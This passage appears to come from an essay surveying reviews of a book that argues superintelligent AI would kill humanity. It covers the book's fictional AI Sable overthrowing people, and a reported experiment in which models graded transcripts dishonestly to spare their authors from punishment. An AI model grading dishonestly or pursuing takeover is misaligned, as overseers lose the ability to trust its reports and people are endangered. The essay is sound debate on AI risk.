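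Harms also described Bentham's Bulldog as more confident of a good outcome than the average expert. Another reader objected that a survey of thousands of AI experts found a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance of doom, and that expert forecasters put it below 1 per cent. By that measure Bentham's Bulldog is fairly typical, and the burden is on Harms and his colleagues to explain why they differ so much from the rest.

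### What the newspapers made of it

The review in The Argument opens with the claim that the only question that matters about a book predicting everyone's death is whether the prediction is correct, but few newspaper critics limited their reviews to that question.

Some reviewers were persuaded, or nearly so. In the Guardian, David Shariatmadari found the book clear and its conclusions hard to accept, and thought anyone who cares about the future should read it. Tom Whipple, the science editor of the Times, found its claims credible. He hoped Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong, but could see no way to avoid the outcome they predict. Kevin Canfield of the San Francisco Chronicle found the arguments powerful.

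The hostile reviews differ more from one another. Stephen Marche, who reviewed the book for the New York Times, likened it to a Scientology manual. Reading it made him feel shut in with annoying students who were trying magic mushrooms for the first time. In the Washington Post, Grace Byron thought it read like the work of "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored", though she accepted that they know their subject. These judgements of style and manner may explain why some readers give up on the book, but they have no bearing on whether a superintelligence would kill people.

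Adam Becker made a more substantial complaint in the Atlantic, calling Yudkowsky and Soares earnest but "just wrong" and saying they had failed to make a scientific case based on evidence. Christiano, who thinks the danger is real, similarly remarked that Yudkowsky brings little new evidence. In New Scientist, Jacob Aron found the book extremely readable but its argument fatally flawed, and thought people would do better to work on problems such as climate change. Alexander answers objections like Aron's by saying that two things can be dangerous at once, so evidence about one does not show that the other is harmless.

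Steven Levy of Wired had a gut feeling that the book's scenarios were too bizarre to be true, but he could not be sure. He thought the proposed remedies were even less likely than extinction. Ian Leslie of the Observer enjoyed the book but was not convinced that superintelligence is near or that it would probably destroy humanity. Only the second doubt affects the book's thesis, since Yudkowsky and Soares do not say when anyone will build superintelligence.

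Reviews for and against the book appeared under The Spectator's name. Paul Wood called the book important and wanted readers to consider its arguments while they still could. *The end is nigh* criticized the book's fiction, its technical analysis and, above all, its geopolitics. The reviewer thought enforcing the ban would carry a huge risk of nuclear war, and doubted that China would accept an American attack on North Korea over AI research. Readers had made much the same objection to the op-ed in 2023.

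### What the specialists made of it

People who work on AI or write about it regularly were more likely to take the danger seriously but reject the authors' certainty. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims about language models, summed up his advice as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he placed the truth between the New York Times's comparison with Scientology and the physicist Max Tegmark's praise for "the most important book of the decade". His full review for the Times Literary Supplement called the situation worrying, but not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest.

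Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, describes himself as a boring moderate who puts the chance of doom below 25 per cent. Much of his criticism concerns the story of Sable, an AI that gets much smarter when it runs on more chips at once. This depends on a new technique that he thinks nobody has yet invented. He objects that assuming such a technique replaces a world of many competing AIs, which improve over several years, with one in which a single AI suddenly turns dangerous. In his view, if Yudkowsky and Soares think the technique is likely, it is their main disagreement with moderates and they should defend it. If they don't, he wonders why they put it in the story.

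Alexander also raises an objection that none of the 2022 critics had made. People constantly hear about possible disasters, such as falling sperm counts, the collapse of insect populations or a sudden change in ocean currents. Any of these would have enormous consequences if it were true, but most people ignore them until the evidence is firmer. This habit has prevented many needless emergencies, but it also left governments unprepared for COVID-19 when the virus was still confined to China. Alexander suspects that readers dismiss warnings about AI out of the same habit, and that a more convincing book would explain why they should make an exception. He admits that he dismisses some of the other warnings himself after a brief look.

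On policy, he wanted to know how to get the major powers to agree to a ban. He never doubted that they could enforce one if they all agreed. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly suggest that leaders announce their willingness to sign a treaty and that everyone else spread the word, protest and vote. He still called the book impressive and would recommend it to ordinary readers.

Kraus argues that the case depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. He finds the story of Sable least believable in its answer to the third. Sable is clever enough to solve the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most important open problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Intelligence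 agencies blame its attacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI of starting a plague that lasts for years. Kraus also thinks Sable's successes show where people could stop such an AI, for example by guarding the model against theft and tightening security at biology laboratories. He warns sceptics that uncertainty doesn't justify confidence that humanity will survive, and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

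### The missing step in the title

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he calls the book's first two parts the best available introduction to the danger for general readers, and advises them to skip the last part. He would happily recommend the book even though he rejects its thesis.

Shlegeris's main objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares move between two versions of that thesis. In the first, everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's. Shlegeris has a good deal of sympathy for this version. The second, like the book's title, drops the condition about techniques. It follows from the first only if nothing likely to change before superintelligence arrives will make much difference. By then, powerful AIs may have been in use for years, and researchers may have had long experience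 with systems that do unintended and harmful things. Shlegeris thinks those years offer many chances to reduce the risk, and he says the book contains almost nothing about them.

Christiano made a less sharp version of this objection in 2022, when he too expected weaker AIs to change the world first. Shlegeris had argued for the stronger conclusion until about five years earlier, when he began to change his mind about how fast AI would take off. He could support the weaker thesis that it is unclear whether humanity will survive, that every reason for hope has flaws, and that companies are not on course to justify confidence in their systems.

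Soares answered that he doubts a lot of work by unintelligent AIs can add up to a solution. One researcher who had pressed the same objection as Shlegeris was then asked whether alignment could keep up if companies spent only about 5 per cent of their AIs' work on it. The researcher admitted not having analysed the question properly, and expected to end up thinking the risk was higher. Shlegeris's objection is still a good one, because an opportunity to reduce the risk makes extinction less certain, but its strength depends on how fully companies would use that opportunity.

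### Reviews and second thoughts from 2026

Bentham's Bulldog was one of several people who returned to the book in 2026. On 20 January, he raised his estimate of the chance that a superintelligence could defeat humanity from 70 to 80 per cent, after learning that a powerful model could probably run on a personal computer. This raised his overall estimate from about 2.3 to 2.6 per cent.

In February, Brobin (2026) complained in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Yudkowsky and Soares do not argue for the thesis they state. The thesis is about present techniques, but Brobin found only a brief account of how those techniques work and almost nothing about current safety research. He wanted to know, for example, why people wouldn't notice serious misalignment before an AI became able to kill everyone. Christiano had likewise complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky ignored the most serious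 proposals. Also in February 2026, the physician Mark Huntington reviewed the book for the journal Family Medicine. He accepted the threat and grouped it with climate change and nuclear war as a concern for family doctors.

The newsletter Changing Lanes published a more interesting change of mind. Its reviewer had set out the book's case as a series of claims that must all be true, and thought the weakest was in chapter 3. The reviewer argued that a chess program defends its queen without wanting anything, and that a navigation system that finds a way around a closed road may be no different. This objection is close to Grace's doubt about goal-directedness. It partly misunderstands the book, because Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" only to describe behaviour. But the reviewer also asked why general problem-solving should produce lasting goals that an AI would protect from change, which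 is a fair question under either meaning of "wanting".

When the review reappeared in 2026, the reviewer added a note about an Anthropic experiment. Researchers asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author. The models gave good grades about 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers said that a good grade would lead to punishment, the figure for the same transcripts fell to 3 per cent. The reviewer concluded that the models were choosing answers based on the consequences they expected, and called this a gesture toward a goal.

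The experiment supports chapter 3 on that point. It supports chapter 4 less, since the models seem to have been sparing someone from punishment, which is hardly an alien aim. But they did so by grading dishonestly, and their developers presumably would not want a grader that decides for itself when to be accurate.

### Which objections were old

Many of the specialists' objections had already appeared in the 2022 replies, but the reviewers in the table who objected mainly to style raised none of them.

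| Reviewer | Main objection | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Kraus | Three questions remain open | Christiano and Grace, 2022 |
| Shlegeris | The world will change before superintelligence arrives | Christiano, 2022 |
| Alexander, on Sable | One AI turns dangerous too suddenly | Christiano, 2022 |
| Changing Lanes | AI may not develop lasting goals | Grace, 2022 |
| Brobin | The book neglects current safety research | Christiano, 2022 |
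| Becker (the Atlantic) | The case lacks scientific evidence | Christiano, 2022, in a milder form |
| The Spectator (*The end is nigh*) | Enforcing a ban could start a nuclear war | Readers of the op-ed, 2023 |
| Alexander, on speculative risks | The book doesn't explain why AI deserves an exception | None |
| Aron (New Scientist) | Other problems deserve the effort more | None |
| Marche (the New York Times), Byron (the Washington Post) | Mainly style and manner | None |

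Collier and MacAskill, whose reviews also drew replies from MIRI, belong with the first group.

### Verdicts on confidence

The first verdict is generous. Harms explains why the authors are confident, but his explanation depends on the failures that Christiano had called weak evidence.

| Objection | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: the assertions are stronger than the arguments | Answered outside it | Harms says the confidence comes from years of failed attempts, not from the book alone |
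| Christiano: MIRI's failures say little about how hard alignment is (11) | Unanswered | Harms cites the failures again without showing that they count for more |
| Christiano: Yudkowsky has predicted the course of science badly (12) | Unanswered | No reply found |
| Christiano: AI may learn to think by imitating people (20) | Unanswered | No reply found, and developers now combine imitation with rewards for results |
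| Christiano: only one route to safety has to work (21) | Answered in the text | Chapter 10: every route must work in conditions that nobody can test |
| Christiano: predictions about a later stage cannot be checked (23) | Unanswered | No later set of joint predictions found |
| Shlegeris: the title drops the condition in the thesis | Answered outside it | Soares doubts that weaker AIs could do enough useful work on alignment |
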